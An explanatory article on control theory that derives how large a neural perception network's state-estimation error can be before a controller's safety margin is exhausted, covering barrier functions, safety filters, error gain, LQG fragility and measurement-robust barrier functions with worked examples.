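# How much perception error a controller can tolerate and stay safe

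## How a controller's safety margin sets a limit on perception error

Many robots, cars and aircraft steer using cameras. A neural network turns each image into a few numbers, such as the vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and a controller turns those numbers into steering and braking commands. The network's numbers are always somewhat wrong, but a sound controller keeps a safety margin between the vehicle and danger, and small errors use up only part of it. Engineers can often calculate how large the error can get before the margin runs out. This limit is in physical units, such as half a metre, and can serve as a requirement on the network.

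The calculation comes from control theory, the mathematics of systems that use feedback to correct their own motion. It determines how accurate a network has to be for the machine around it to be safe, which measuring accuracy on test images does not establish.

### The loop from camera to motion

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, divide such a machine into four parts. Their example is an airplane that taxis by itself and must not leave the taxiway. A sensor, here a camera, records an image. A perception network converts the image into an estimate of the airplane's position. A controller converts the estimate into a command, and the airplane moves. The camera then records the next image from the new position.

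The *state* is the set of physical quantities that determine how the system will move, such as position, speed and tilt. The *state estimate* is the value of the state that the perception network passes to the controller. The *perception error* is the estimate minus the true state. If the airplane is 0.3 m left of the centre line and the network's output is 0.5 m left, the error is 0.2 m.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the whole cycle as one equation. With the letters slightly changed, it is

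x(t+1) = F( x(t), k( p( x(t), w ) ) )

Here x(t) is the state at step t, and w represents conditions such as light, rain and fog. The function p represents the camera and network together, k is the controller, and F is the physics that determines the next state. Because p is inside the loop, each error changes the next state and therefore the next image. Errors of 0.2 m that always point the same way push a car steadily to one side, while errors of the same size that alternate in sign largely cancel, even though the average size of the error over a fixed set of photographs is the same in both cases.

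The methods below assume a two-stage design, in which an estimator computes the system's state and a controller acts on that estimate. They don't cover some experimental vehicles in which a single network turns pixels directly into steering commands, because there is no state estimate whose error could be limited. One good reason to use two stages is the certainty equivalence principle from control theory. As Miao and colleagues point out, this principle lets engineers design the estimator and the controller separately, under suitable assumptions, without losing optimality.

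The safety goal also needs a mathematical form, usually a function h of the state that is positive where the system is safe, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. In the same paper's lane-keeping example, a car is unsafe once its offset from the lane centre reaches half the lane width, so h is half the lane width minus the size of the offset. The *safe set* is all states where h is zero or positive. A set is *forward invariant* if a system that starts in it always stays in it. In this literature, "the system is safe" means that the safe set is forward invariant.

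### Why the network has no specification of its own

A proof about any component needs a formal specification, an exact mathematical statement of what the component must do. This is easy to write for a program that sorts a list, but hard for a lane-detecting network. The network should output 0.3 m whenever the image shows a car 0.3 m left of centre, and that condition has no mathematical content until somebody defines which images it covers. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels is a list of 1.8 million numbers, and nobody can write down the collection of all lists that mean "0.3 m left of centre", which includes pictures taken at dusk, in rain, over worn paint and behind a truck. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) gives the example of "road strongly bends to the right", a condition it calls practically impossible to express as constraints on the input.

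Researchers have partial substitutes. The most common is robustness, which means that a small change to the pixels should produce only a small change in the output. But a network that outputs "centred" for every image passes any robustness test. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues survey such properties and conclude that robustness analysis is useful but insufficient, because some mistakes affect the vehicle far more than others.

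Two years before that survey, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) proposed avoiding the difficulty by specifying the whole system instead of the learned component. For example, "keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is an exact requirement that does not mention a network, but it also gives the people who train the network no target. The later survey acknowledges that the constraints its authors had derived from system-level goals showed where to search for failures but fell short of a specification for the network.

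*Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) turns a mathematical condition for a controller's safety into a specification for measurement error. For a known physical system and a known safe set, the condition holds as long as the error stays below a calculable bound. The specification compares the network's output with the true state, both of which are a few numbers, so nobody has to define what a lane looks like. Checking that the network meets the specification still requires knowing what it does with the images.

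### The barrier condition and the safety filter

To get a number from a safe set, we need a test of whether a command given now helps keep the system inside the set. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the oldest such test, from the 1940s, to the mathematician Nagumo, who proved that for smooth h a set is invariant exactly when h is not decreasing at any point on the set's edge. This condition is awkward for design on its own because it doesn't constrain a vehicle until the vehicle is already at the edge. A *control barrier function* (CBF) extends the condition to the interior by letting h fall, but only slowly when h is small.

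Suppose the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) is the motion the system has with no input, like a car coasting or a pole tipping over, and g(x)u is the effect of the input u. Then h is a CBF if at every state some permitted input satisfies

∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

∇h(x) is the gradient, which gives the change in h per unit change in each component of the state. The first term is the rate at which h changes through the system's own motion. The second is the rate at which h changes through the input, which is the only part the controller can influence. The right side is the fastest decrease allowed. The function α is increasing and is zero at zero, so the allowed decrease shrinks as the state approaches the edge and is zero at the edge. In the simplest case, α(h) is a constant k times h. Then h can decrease at a rate of at most k times its current value, so it never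 drops below zero.

The CBF condition adds little restriction, according to a theorem that Ames and colleagues report. If the safe set is closed and bounded with a regular boundary, and some feedback controller can keep the system in the set, then h meets the condition there for some α.

A *safety filter* puts the condition to work. It takes the command that some other controller or a human pilot proposes, passes it on if it satisfies the inequality, and otherwise substitutes the nearest command that does. Because u enters the inequality linearly, a computer can find that nearest command many times a second. Filters built on this theory have reached demanding hardware. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew one on a modified F-16 fighter, in fourteen test scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, acceleration and position. The pilots sometimes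 tried to break the limits on purpose, and the filter held them every time. (It blends the pilot's command with a pre-planned recovery manoeuvre, a variant that avoids solving an optimisation problem in flight.)

Every term of the inequality contains the true state x, but the onboard computer has only an estimate of it. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, observe that most safety filters assume perfect state information. They tested a standard CBF filter without it on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that had to walk between two obstacles using only its own motion sensors. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers added a sideways offset of 15 cm to its estimated position. It crossed the keep-out boundary around an obstacle in three of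 ten runs. Ten runs are few, and part of the error was artificial, but a standard filter also failed on the simulated Segway of Dean and colleagues, where a constant offset of 0.2 in the measured pitch angle let the vehicle tip out of its safe set.

One more tool is needed to say how much damage a given error can do. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is an upper limit on how much its value can change per unit change in its input. If a quantity has Lipschitz constant L and the perception error is at most ε, its value at the true state differs from its value at the estimate by at most L times ε. Hu (2023), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safety of Perception-Based Control, Part II*, a set of lecture notes, goes through the barrier condition and applies this bound term by term. The consequence is simple. Say a command satisfies the inequality at the estimate with an amount s to spare.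 It then also satisfies the inequality at the true state, provided that Lε is no larger than s. The tolerance, meaning the largest perception error under which one can prove the system safe, is at least s/L. (Dean and colleagues write the allowance for error into the condition itself, which gives the measurement-robust CBF.)

### A robot that stops short of a wall

A robot drives straight toward a wall and must not touch it. The designer places a stopping line 0.5 m before the wall and sets the robot's speed to k times its estimated distance from that line. If k is 1 per second, the robot moves at 2 m/s when the estimate is 2 m, slows as the estimate shrinks, and stops when the estimate reaches zero.

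With perfect perception, the robot comes to rest at the line. If the network overestimates the distance by 0.2 m, the estimate is still 0.2 m when the robot reaches the line, so the robot keeps rolling and comes to rest 0.2 m past the line, 0.3 m from the wall. If the error varies but never exceeds 0.2 m, the robot may stop sooner but cannot get closer than 0.3 m to the wall. An overestimate of 0.5 m moves the resting point to the wall, so the network must be accurate to within 0.5 m to avoid contact. This limit does not depend on the speed constant k.

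The barrier condition gives the same figure. Let h be the true distance d to the wall. The robot's speed v is the rate at which h falls, so with α(h) = kh the condition is v ≤ kd. The controller sets v = k(d̂ − 0.5), where d̂ is the estimated distance in metres, so at d̂ the condition holds with 0.5k to spare. The right-hand side kd changes by k for each metre of distance, so its Lipschitz constant is k and the tolerance is 0.5k/k = 0.5 m.

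Without the line, there is no tolerance for perception error. If a driver always demands full speed and a standard safety filter enforces v ≤ kd using the estimate in place of d, the filter permits a speed of exactly k times the estimate. This leaves no margin, so a lasting overestimate of any size ends in contact. The Go2 had much the same problem, since it was further along its path than it estimated. A standard filter lets a system operate right up to the edge of its safe set, which is useful when the state is known exactly but leaves no room for perception error.

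The designer can make the controller tolerate larger errors by moving the line farther from the wall. A line at 0.8 m allows errors of up to 0.8 m, but it also keeps a robot with good perception from using the last 0.8 m of floor. If the robot must come within 0.6 m of the wall to pick up a box, this limits how far back the line can go. With the line m metres from the wall and an error of up to ε in either direction, the robot may stop anywhere between m − ε and m + ε. To avoid the wall and still reach the box, m − ε must be above zero and m + ε must be at most 0.6 m. Both are possible only if ε is below 0.3 m, and errors close to that limit require the line to be at about 0.3 m. If the network's worst error is 0.4 m, no position of the line meets both conditions. A robot with a bad network can always be kept safe if it has enough empty space, so it is usually the task that makes accuracy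 necessary.

The example is a simple case because only overestimates are dangerous and an error of 0.2 m shifts the resting point by exactly 0.2 m. A machine that has inertia or has to balance can stray by more than the perception error that disturbed it.

### The argument in four premises

The reasoning about the wall carries over to other systems as an argument with four premises:

1. Engineers can write the safety goal as a safe set.
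2. The given controller keeps the system in that set for all perception errors up to some size.
3. Engineers can compute that size.
4. The network's error stays below it at every state the system reaches.

Therefore the system is safe.

The form of the argument is sound, and computer scientists call it assume-guarantee reasoning. In the version by Păsăreanu and colleagues, one proves that the controller and the physics are safe under some assumption about perception, and separately that the camera and network satisfy that assumption. This is useful because the first proof deals with the vehicle's equations, for which engineers have well-tested tools, and doesn't require analyzing the network's internals. The argument guarantees safety for an actual machine only if its premises hold for that machine, and each of them can fail.

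Premise 1 requires a state that includes everything the safety goal mentions. This is easy for a wall or a lane. A goal such as "keep your distance from other vehicles" requires an entry for each vehicle, and a network can miss a vehicle completely, as happened in bad weather in one of Miao and colleagues' driving simulations. A missed vehicle is hard to express as an error of some number of metres in a coordinate.

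Premise 2 is a claim about a particular controller, and showing that the controller works well under ordinary conditions is not enough to establish it. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) studied an electric motor whose speed and current both had to stay between −0.5 and 0.5. They compared four stable controllers, meaning that each brings an undisturbed motor to rest. With estimation errors and outside disturbances of up to 0.05, they verified that three of the controllers were safe over the next 15 control steps (0.3 seconds), but could not verify the fourth. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) sets up the same problem for nonlinear systems, which is to determine whether a given controller keeps the system safe up to a chosen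 end time when the error varies over time in the worst possible way.

As for premise 3, Wang and colleagues varied the error bound for one of the verified controllers. They could guarantee safety at 0.05 but not at 0.1. That threshold is weak evidence of how much error the controller can actually tolerate. Their analysis began from an estimated speed and current of 0.45 each, so with an error of 0.1 the true values could already be 0.55, outside the safe set, before the controller acted. The method also computes a region somewhat larger than the one the motor can really reach, so a failure to verify doesn't prove danger. A computed tolerance is typically an error size below which safety is certain, while larger errors may or may not do harm.

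A single limit on perception error also rules out some harmless errors, such as a large underestimate of the distance to the wall, which only makes the robot stop early, or a brief one-metre error when the wall is still ten metres away. Păsăreanu and colleagues instead compute the *weakest assumption*, which permits exactly the sequences of network outputs that keep the system safe. However, their method works on a model with discrete steps and values, and it produces a diagram of permitted sequences rather than an error limit in metres.

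Premise 4 looks circular, because the states the system reaches depend on the errors made along the way. The circularity goes away if the error bound is uniform, meaning it holds at every state in the safe set. The bound then applies wherever the system is in the set, and this keeps the system from leaving. But a uniform bound is hard for a neural network to meet, because a low average error is not enough. Hu notes that some uniform bound must exist over a closed and bounded safe set when the scene never changes and the network and image formation are both continuous. This doesn't show how large the bound is, and real scenes do change. Păsăreanu and colleagues considered a formal proof of this premise infeasible for their airplane, and proposed monitoring the network's outputs during operation instead.

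## Linear controllers: the safety margin divided by the error gain

The robot in front of the wall strayed by no more than its perception error, but other machines can stray by two, ten or a thousand times as much. Engineers can calculate this multiple, called the *error gain*, if the machine's equations of motion are linear and the controller's command is a weighted sum of present and past estimates. The largest perception error the controller can tolerate is then the safety margin divided by the error gain.

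### Adding up the effects of past errors

In a linear system the effects of separate causes add. With perception errors e, the state at step t is

x(t) = x₀(t) + Φ(1)e(t−1) + Φ(2)e(t−2) + Φ(3)e(t−3) + …

Here x₀(t) is where the system would be with perfect perception, including the effects of wind, bumps and changes of target. The number Φ(j) is the displacement j steps after an error of size one that lasted a single step. Suppose the errors can take any values up to size ε. The state moves farthest when the sign of each error makes every term push in the same direction, and the displacement then approaches ε times

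G = |Φ(1)| + |Φ(2)| + |Φ(3)| + …

This sum is the error gain. If the responses are 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and then zero, a constant error of one displaces the state by 0.6, but an error that changes sign at the right moment displaces it by 1.0. A test with only constant errors would therefore miss the worst case.

Let r be the largest deviation that the safe set allows, and d the largest deviation that disturbances cause under perfect perception. The state stays within d + Gε, so it stays safe if

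ε ≤ (r − d) / G

For a single constrained coordinate this tolerance is exact, because above it some permitted combination of disturbances and errors takes the state past r. (A real network's errors depend on the scene and may never follow that sequence.)

*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) proves a version of this inequality for a vehicle that follows a moving target. In that version, r marks the region where a bound on the network's error is known, and the vehicle stays inside that region if the inequality holds.

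Dean and Recht also show why the bound must be uniform. In their example, the system is one-dimensional and unstable, and the network is perfect throughout an interval except at one point, where it outputs zero. A suitably chosen target path takes the system through that point. The controller then misses one correction, and the system lands on the edge of the interval, where the network also outputs zero. From there the state grows without limit, even though the network's average error over the interval is zero.

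### An unstable system with one state

Take the system dx/dt = ax + u with a positive, which must keep |x| ≤ r. Without control it moves away from zero ever faster, as a falling broomstick does. The controller pushes back in proportion to the estimate, u = −k(x + e), which gives

dx/dt = −(k − a)x − ke

The constant k must exceed a, or the push is too weak to bring the state back. The effect of an error fades at the rate k − a, so an error made s seconds ago still contributes −k·exp(−(k−a)s) times its size. These contributions all have the same sign, which makes a constant error the worst one. Adding them over all past times gives

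G = ∫₀^∞ k·exp(−(k−a)s) ds = k/(k − a)

Without disturbances the tolerance is r/G = r(1 − a/k).

Checking the edge of the safe set gives the same answer. At x = r the most harmful error is −ε, and the state then changes at the rate −(k − a)r + kε. This rate is zero or negative exactly when ε ≤ r(1 − a/k), and the same holds at −r by symmetry. The safe set is therefore forward invariant under this bound. Under a larger constant error, the state converges to an equilibrium outside the set.

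If a is zero, the gain is 1 for every k. That was the case of the robot and the wall, and it is why the speed constant dropped out there. For an unstable system the gain is always above 1, and a stronger controller lowers it. With a = r = 1:

| k | Error gain | Tolerance | Largest input demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 5 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.9 | 19 |

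The last column, r(2k − a), is the largest input the controller applies, which occurs when the state is at the edge and the error exaggerates it by the full tolerance. Raising k from 2 to 4 adds 0.25 to the tolerance but more than doubles the largest input, and further increases in k add even less to the tolerance.

An actuator that can't deliver an input of 7 may still be strong enough. Holding the state at the edge takes an input of only ar, which is 1 in this example. A controller with k = 4 whose commands are clipped at a little over 1 pushes hard enough at the edge under every error up to 0.75, so it has the same tolerance as the unclipped controller. The large inputs come from keeping the control law strictly linear.

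Disturbances use up part of the margin. An outside push of up to 0.5 can move the state by up to 0.5/(k − a). For k = 2 this shift is 0.5, which halves the tolerance to 0.25. For k = 4 it is about 0.17, and the tolerance falls only from 0.75 to 0.625. The actuator must also be strong enough to cancel the push.

### A limit that no controller can beat

As k grows, the tolerance approaches r but never reaches it. A controller that uses past estimates or a nonlinear law could not reach r either.

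Suppose the error can be as large as r. Consider two runs, one starting at x = r and the other at x = −r, and let the network output zero in both. Its error is r in size at the start and stays within r as long as both runs are safe. The controller receives the same estimates in both runs, so it applies the same inputs. The distance between the runs then grows as 2r·exp(at), whatever those inputs are. The safe set is only 2r wide, so one of the runs must leave it.

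Starting near the centre only delays the failure. With a = r = 1 and starting points of 0.01 and −0.01, the runs are more than 2 apart after 4.6 seconds.

The system has an error limit of r, and each controller has its own tolerance below that limit. A network that is too inaccurate for one controller may therefore be accurate enough for another. With a = r = 1, errors up to 0.6 are too large for the controller with k = 2, but raising k to 4 makes them tolerable without retraining the network. If the errors reach 1.1, no controller can keep the system safe, and the engineers need a better network, another sensor or a wider safe set.

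Schmidt, Osinenko and Streif (2025), in *Some remarks on practical stabilization via CLF-based control under measurement noise*, describe the same conflict for nonlinear systems that a controller must bring to rest. The controller has to choose one input that works for every state that could have produced the measurement. As the possible error grows, the set of such inputs shrinks and can become empty.

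What the camera can see also limits a system. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, studied a simulated cart that balances a one-metre pole. The camera measures the position of one point on the pole, and the researchers lowered that point by hiding the top of the pole. They use a theorem from robust control, the branch of control theory that deals with uncertain models and sensors. In its simplest form the theorem involves two numbers:

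- p, the factor by which a deviation grows at each step if nobody controls the system;
- q, the growth factor of a motion in which the pole and cart move but the observed point stays still.

Every linear controller that stabilises such a system amplifies measurement errors of some frequency by at least |(pq − 1)/(p − q)|. The error gain takes oscillating errors into account, so the error gain for the observed point must be at least this large. When p and q are close, a falling pole looks almost like a motion that the camera cannot see, and the bound becomes large. With the masses and time step of the experiment, the bound is about 2.1 when the camera sees a point 0.9 m up the pole, 2.9 at 0.8 m and 3.9 at 0.7 m. When the camera sees the top of the pole, there is no hidden motion and the bound is 1.

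Xu and colleagues then trained controllers by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and tested each in 100 ten-second episodes. One version used a neural network that estimated the point's position from colour images, with a typical error of 0.25% of the measured range. It kept the pole up for the full episode 58% of the time when the camera saw the top of the pole, 1% of the time at 0.9 m and never at 0.8 m. The network's accuracy alone could not have predicted these differences, because it was the same at every height. With depth images, whose typical error was 0.03%, the success rates were 100%, 99% and 69%.

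These results agree with the theorem's prediction that errors matter more at lower heights, but amplified error doesn't fully explain them, because at 0.7 m the learned controller failed in every episode even with exact measurements. Xu and colleagues suspect that learning, rather than control, is limited in the harder settings, because only nearly optimal behaviour would earn any useful reward and the learner would have little to improve on.

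### Designing for the worst moment

So far the controller was given and its tolerance followed. Designers can also search for the controller with a suitable error gain. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, do this for a vehicle that must follow a sequence of waypoints, each within a fixed distance of the previous one. (Dean also led the later work on measurement-robust barrier functions, which extends the idea to nonlinear systems.)

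The first decision is how to score a controller. The most common method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, minimises an average of squared deviations and control effort under random noise, but a car with a tiny average deviation can still hit the kerb. Peak-norm control, also called L1 control, minimises the largest deviation that any permitted disturbance and error can cause at any moment, which is what a safe set limits.

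For waypoint tracking, the designer sets a maximum acceptable tracking error for each coordinate and a maximum command for each actuator. The score is the largest possible ratio of any tracking error or command to its limit, over all permitted waypoint sequences and all perception errors up to the assumed size. If the score is below 1, every limit holds at every step. Dean, Matni and colleagues turn this into a standard L1 problem by including the tracking error in the state and treating each jump to a new waypoint as a disturbance.

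The optimisation chooses the responses Φ(1), Φ(2) and so on instead of the controller's weights. Engineers can build a controller that produces any responses satisfying certain linear equations. The score is a convex function of the responses, so a computer can find the best ones without getting stuck at a local optimum. In practice the list of responses must be finite, and in the experiments it stops after 200 steps.

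The linear equations also link the response to errors with the response to waypoints, so a designer can't make both as small as desired. Dean and Recht's version requires that the tracking deviation under perfect perception, plus the assumed error ε times the error gain, be no larger than the available margin. A designer can find the largest error the method can accommodate by raising ε until this constraint has no solution.

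In L1 control, unlike LQG control, designing the estimator and the controller separately can worsen performance, and the best controller need not contain a recognisable estimate of the full state. The perception network remains a separate component because it outputs a position with a measurable error.

### Why good performance does not imply a large tolerance

An LQG controller is optimal on average for its assumed noise, but that doesn't guarantee it will tolerate slightly different errors. It combines a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by blending the model's predictions with the measurements, and a feedback law that acts on the estimate. By 1977, control theorists knew that the same feedback law, given the exact state in continuous time, stays stable even if the actuators have only half their modelled strength. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that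 no stability margin is guaranteed when the law uses the filter's estimate instead.

The proof is an example with two states, one actuator and one sensor. Let q be the weight that the designer puts on deviations and σ the intensity of the random disturbances, and define f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). If the actuator is m times as strong as modelled, the system can be stable only if

1 + (1 − m)df > 0, that is, m < 1 + 1/(df)

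With q = σ = 60, f and d are both 10, so the system becomes unstable if the actuator is more than 1% too strong. Increasing q and σ can make this margin arbitrarily small.

Doyle's example is about a misjudged actuator, but it also applies to perception, because in a loop with one actuator and one sensor, a factor m has the same effect on stability in either place. A network that overstates the measured position by slightly more than 1% would therefore destabilise the system too. This means the error gain for that position must be at least 100. With a smaller gain, an error of 1% of the position would cause a deviation smaller than the position that produced the error, and the disturbance would die out. The tolerance is therefore at most a hundredth of the allowed deviation.

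*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) reports that a discrete-time version of the example remains stable only for m between 0.9802 and 1.0007. By the same reasoning, its error gain is above 1,000.

Doyle concluded that designers have to test the margins of each LQG design, though he did not show that every LQG controller is fragile. Fragility also occurs outside constructed examples. *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026) applies LQG control to the alignment of a detector's optics. In that study, every LQG controller that beat the existing hand-tuned one on both performance measures had poor stability margins, so the final designs add an explicit robustness bound.

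Better sensors can even make a controller more fragile. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) examine a variant of Doyle's example in which the strength of the actuator has to be learned from data. They let a parameter σ, which sets both the sensor noise and the penalty on control effort, go to zero. The cost of the optimal controller approaches a constant, so performance stays good if the learned strength is exact. But the extra cost of a small error in that strength grows in proportion to σ^(−3/2), so reducing σ by a factor of 100 makes the same error add about 1,000 times as much cost. The optimal controller becomes so aggressive that the system is barely stable. Lee and colleagues also find that in discrete time the feedback law can have arbitrarily small margins even when it receives the exact state, so the filter isn't always the cause.

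One remedy, which Doyle suggested, is to design the filter for fictitious noise that the real system doesn't have, but the controller is then no longer optimal for the real noise. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, show that a similar trade-off is unavoidable for a class of estimators. They consider a linear system with Gaussian noise and a filter that corrects its prediction by a fixed multiple of the difference between the measured and the predicted output. They measure accuracy by the mean squared estimation error under the noise seen in training, and sensitivity by how fast that error rises as the variance of the sensor noise increases. They prove that the lowest achievable sensitivity strictly falls as the permitted error rises. The Kalman filter, which is the most accurate under the training noise, is the most sensitive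 of the filters on this trade-off curve.

The paper illustrates the effect with a simulated vehicle that follows a path. With the expected noise, a controller with a Kalman filter tracked the path better than one with a less sensitive filter. When the noise variance was 25 times as large, the controller with the less sensitive filter did better. The paper gives numerical evidence for this trade-off in the complete loop of filter and controller, but no proof.

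The title overstates what the theorem shows about safety. Al Makdah and colleagues point out that their sensitivity measure averages over all noise with a given variance and doesn't measure the damage from the worst single error. A filter can do well by this measure and still leave the loop with a large error gain. The main proof also assumes a system that is stable without control, for which the least sensitive filter ignores the camera. They also extend the trade-off to unstable systems, but there the estimation error grows without limit if the filter ignores the camera, so the filter must remain somewhat sensitive to the camera's errors.

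## Measurement-robust barrier functions and the tolerance at each state

An error gain describes a linear system, which responds to a perception error the same way in every state. In a nonlinear system, an error that is harmless in one state can be dangerous in another. Dean and colleagues handle this with a *measurement-robust control barrier function* (MR-CBF), a barrier function whose condition is an inequality that includes an allowance for perception error. Solving that inequality for the error gives a tolerance at each state.

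### From the estimate to the true state

Two abbreviations shorten the barrier condition: L_f h(x) for ∇h(x)·f(x), the effect of the system's own motion on h, and L_g h(x) for ∇h(x)·g(x), the effect of each unit of input. The condition then requires

c(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x))

to be zero or positive at the true state x. The controller receives only the estimate x̂ and a bound ε on the distance between x̂ and x, so it can evaluate c(x̂, u) but not c(x, u).

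Lipschitz constants limit how far apart these two values can be. Let Lip(F) be the Lipschitz constant of a function F, and let α∘h be the function that applies h first and then α. Going from x̂ to x lowers

- L_f h by at most Lip(L_f h)·ε,
- α∘h by at most Lip(α∘h)·ε,
- L_g h·u by at most Lip(L_g h)·ε·|u|, where |u| is the size of the input.

Together these give

c(x, u) ≥ c(x̂, u) − ε·[Lip(L_f h) + Lip(α∘h) + Lip(L_g h)·|u|]

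A controller that keeps the right-hand side at zero or above satisfies the barrier condition at the true state, wherever that state lies within ε of the estimate. Dean and colleagues prove that the safe set is then forward invariant. The function h is an MR-CBF if, for every estimate that can occur, some input makes the right-hand side positive.

For the robot in front of the wall, h is the distance d, the input is the speed v, and α(h) = kh. The robot moves only when commanded, so L_f h is zero, and L_g h is −1 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is zero. Only α∘h contributes to the allowance, with constant k, and the condition becomes v ≤ k(d̂ − ε). This is the controller with a stopping line ε metres before the wall. The filter produces the line from the error bound, so the designer no longer has to add it by hand.

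Dean and colleagues also assume that a state always produces the same image and that different states produce different images. Hu calls the second assumption very strong. For example, a single image doesn't show how fast a vehicle is moving. However, the inequality requires only an estimate that is always within ε of the true state, whatever sensor or algorithm produced it. The bound can also vary with the image, so the filter can be more conservative in scenes where the network is known to do badly.

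### Why strong inputs carry a larger penalty

One part of the allowance grows with |u| because a larger input does more harm when an estimation error sends it in the wrong direction. Suppose a robot is heading for a post. It should swerve left if it is slightly left of the post's centre and right if it is slightly right of it. If the estimate puts the robot on the wrong side, it will swerve into the post. L_g h gives the direction in which an input helps and how strongly it helps, and Lip(L_g h) limits how quickly both change with the state.

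In a standard safety filter, the permitted inputs lie on one side of a flat boundary. With the new penalty the constraint has the form

L_g h(x̂)u − b|u| + m ≥ 0

where b is ε·Lip(L_g h) and m collects the terms without u. The boundary is now curved. If |L_g h(x̂)| is larger than b, each unit of input in the best direction gains more than it costs, so a strong enough input always satisfies the constraint. If it is smaller, every input costs more than it gains. Zero input is then the best choice, and it works only if m is zero or positive.

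The constraint requires the point (L_g h(x̂)u + m, bu) to lie in the set of points (t, v) with t ≥ |v|. This set is called a second-order cone, and it has the shape of an ordinary cone when v has two components. Finding the permitted input closest to the proposed one is therefore a *second-order cone program*. Such problems are convex, and standard solvers are fast enough to run inside a control loop. For a system with one input, two linear inequalities can replace the cone constraint.

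The safety theorem also requires that the controller's output be locally Lipschitz, meaning roughly that it doesn't jump when the estimate changes slightly. Dean and colleagues didn't prove this for the cone program. They proved it for a relaxed version, which lets the filter violate the constraint but penalizes violations heavily. The relaxed program always has a solution, but that solution doesn't always satisfy the safety condition, so their guarantee applies to the relaxed filter only while it satisfies the original constraint.

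### The largest tolerable error at each state

To get a specification for perception, one asks how large ε can become before no input satisfies the condition. Let D(x) = L_f h(x) + α(h(x)) be the part of the barrier condition without the input, and let L_D = Lip(L_f h) + Lip(α∘h). At an estimate x̂, a suitable input exists if at least one of these holds:

- |L_g h(x̂)| > ε·Lip(L_g h), so that a strong enough input works whatever D is;
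- D(x̂) > ε·L_D, so that zero input works.

Both conditions depend on the estimate x̂, and nobody can know which estimates will occur until the network exists. Dean and colleagues therefore restate the conditions for the true state x, which introduces a factor of 2. The estimate can be ε away from x, so D(x̂) can be lower than D(x) by ε·L_D. The filter then subtracts another ε·L_D because the true state could be anywhere within ε of x̂. D(x) must exceed 2ε·L_D to stay positive after both reductions. The same reasoning doubles the requirement on L_g h.

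The result, their Theorem 3, is that h is an MR-CBF if the error at every safe state x is below

max{ |L_g h(x)| / (2·Lip(L_g h)), [L_f h(x) + α(h(x))] / (2·(Lip(L_f h) + Lip(α∘h))) }

The first term is large where the input has a strong effect on h and that effect changes slowly from state to state. The second is large where the system is well inside the safe set or drifts towards safety without any input. The tolerance is the larger of the two, since either way of satisfying the condition is enough.

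For a closed and bounded safe set, this tolerance has a positive minimum if h satisfies the ordinary barrier condition with strict inequality. Where L_g h is zero, the input has no effect and D must be positive, so the two terms are never both zero. Above the tolerance, an MR-CBF may not exist. Dean and colleagues also use the formula to calculate how densely training images should cover each part of the safe set.

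The tolerance depends on the choice of units, because the error is a single distance that combines all components of the state. An error of 0.1 m counts the same as one of 0.1 radians (almost six degrees), although the first may be negligible for a vehicle whose tilt must be known more precisely than the second. To account for this, engineers can rescale the components before they compute the constants.

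A more serious assumption is that the input is unlimited. If D(x̂) is too small for zero input to work, the filter needs an input of size

|u| = (ε·L_D − D(x̂)) / (|L_g h(x̂)| − ε·Lip(L_g h))

and this grows without bound as ε approaches the limit. A motor has a maximum torque. If the input can point in any direction but its size cannot exceed U, the same derivation replaces the first term of the tolerance with

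[D(x) + |L_g h(x)|·U] / (2·(L_D + Lip(L_g h)·U))

This expression approaches the original first term as U grows, but for a weak motor it can be much smaller.

### A system that needs no perception

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, use a system with one state to compare barrier methods:

dx/dt = x(x − 1.05)(x + 1.05) + (1 − x²)u, with h(x) = 1 − x²

The safe set is the interval from −1 to 1. They observe that h is an MR-CBF for small enough errors. Taking α(r) = r, the formula shows how small. The gradient of h is −2x, so

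L_f h = 2.205x² − 2x⁴, L_g h = −2x(1 − x²), α(h) = 1 − x²

The Lipschitz constants are the steepest slopes of these functions on the safe set, and all three occur at the edges. They are 3.59 for L_f h, 4 for L_g h and 2 for α∘h. The tolerance is therefore the larger of |2x(1 − x²)|/8 and (1 + 1.205x² − 2x⁴)/11.18.

| State x | Term with the input | Term without the input | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
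| 0 | 0 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| 0.55 | 0.096 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| 0.9 | 0.043 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

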